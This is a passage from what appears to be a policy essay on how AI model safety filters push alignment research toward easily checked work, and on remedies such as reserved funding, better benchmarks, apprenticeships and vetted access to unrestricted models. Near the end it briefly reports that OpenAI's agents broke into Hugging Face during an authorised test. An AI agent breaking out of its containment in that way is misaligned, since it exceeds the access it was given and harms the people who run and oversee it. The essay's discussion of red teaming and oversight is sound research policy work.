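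Researchers could measure this drift by adapting the method of Mohnen and Gans, who compared proteins that AlphaFold2 affected to different degrees. Anthropic's filters interrupted far less technical work on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, so they could compare agendas that gained a lot from the change with equally checkable agendas that gained little. If new projects shifted toward the first group after the change, the old filters had probably been keeping people out of those agendas. A similar change in both groups would suggest another cause. Project proposals would be better evidence than conference papers, which appear months later.

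### The rising value of what experiments need

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, gives a reason to resist drift. He distinguishes empirical research, which designs and runs experiments, from conceptual research, which works out what to aim for and how to measure it, and from direct alignment work, which makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. He counts benchmark design as conceptual research, although experimenters usually do it now and often find it the hardest part of their job.

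Cotton-Barratt sees little need to speed up the automation of alignment experiments, because it takes much the same abilities as automating AI research in general, which companies are already pursuing. But if AI makes it easy to run many experiments before it is good at the other kinds of work, he expects whatever complements the experiments to become a higher priority. His main example is deciding more carefully which numbers the experiments should measure or improve.

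In other words, σ is below 1. Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments a year and has one benchmark for deception, which misses lies of omission. Running 10,000 experiments would mostly produce models very good at passing the same benchmark. A second benchmark that caught omissions would make every later experiment more useful, so its value rises with the number of experiments.

Cotton-Barratt describes what ought to happen. Work that becomes more valuable to the field attracts more people only if somebody pays for it, and the person who designs a good benchmark usually gets a small part of the benefit. Somebody has to think of an attack before anyone can design a benchmark for it, so his argument also covers threat modelling, which he doesn't discuss as a separate category.

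Some early drift may even be useful. Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable work first, and under that plan a field that shifts toward such work for two years and then back loses little. The danger is that by then the theorists will have found other jobs, or companies will have used the easier results to build much stronger systems.

### Remedies

Funders could reserve money for the slower agendas instead of rewarding output. Mohnen and Gans's argument supports this, because a laboratory that solves an unfamiliar protein doesn't receive most of the benefit to later AI systems, and so has too little reason to try. The Protein Structure Initiative, an American biology programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, took this approach by choosing proteins from large families in which nobody had solved a structure. Fewer than 3 per cent of its targets led to a deposited structure, and each structure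 cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000. A funder of neglected research has to accept much higher failure rates than a safer programme would have.

The initiative could at least tell when it had succeeded, whereas someone who reserves money for conceptual theory may fund bad ideas for ten years without finding out. Reserved money would also reach only part of the field. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the conference project could examine, only 150 had a verified link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Most of the newcomers answer to universities and ordinary grant committees.

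Another way to counter the drift is to make neglected work easier for assistants to do. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist quoted by Zhao, proposes building better data sets in fields that have made little use of AI. Cotton-Barratt suggests benchmarks and training data for conceptual research, though he calls speeding up its automation "somewhat fraught" because it could also contribute to dangerous technologies. Better data and benchmarks suit problems caused by poor feedback, but they are a bad remedy when a developer has removed a skill on purpose, since good training data for strategic thinking would restore it.

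Human specialists can do the blocked tasks without that risk, but some agendas would need many more of them than others. Using the invented speed-ups, conceptual theory would need 1.4 times as many people to match what it would produce with an unrestricted assistant, while threat modelling and red teaming would need 3.8 times as many. A determined funder could achieve the increase in conceptual theory, particularly if David Demitri Africa is right that academic mathematicians, theorists and senior cognitive scientists are likely to become much more productive, which would raise the return on funding them. Nearly quadrupling the number of good red teamers would be much harder, although companies could recruit some from ordinary computer security.

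Specialists also need junior positions in which to learn. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. If alignment groups also hire fewer beginners because an assistant does the routine work, they may run short of experienced people a few years later. Paid apprenticeships on red teams would cost money immediately but might be the only way to keep training enough specialists.

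Vetted access to unrestricted models directly addresses the drift that removal causes. It could restore much of red teaming's lost speed, but would raise the speed-up for conceptual theory only from 1.4 to 2. We therefore think access should go first to threat modellers and red teamers, and money for theory would do more good if spent on people. A few hundred users with unrestricted models are also easier to supervise than a whole field. The models would still need strict containment, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an authorised test.

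Whoever does the vetting can also cause drift. If a company decides who may use its strongest model, an established security firm will probably get access before a graduate student or a critic of the company, and the student will pick a topic that doesn't require permission. A public body could keep the model on its own computers and let outside teams direct the attacks under supervision. The UK AI Security Institute already has much of the expertise, though the trouble in its July tests shows how hard this would be to do safely.
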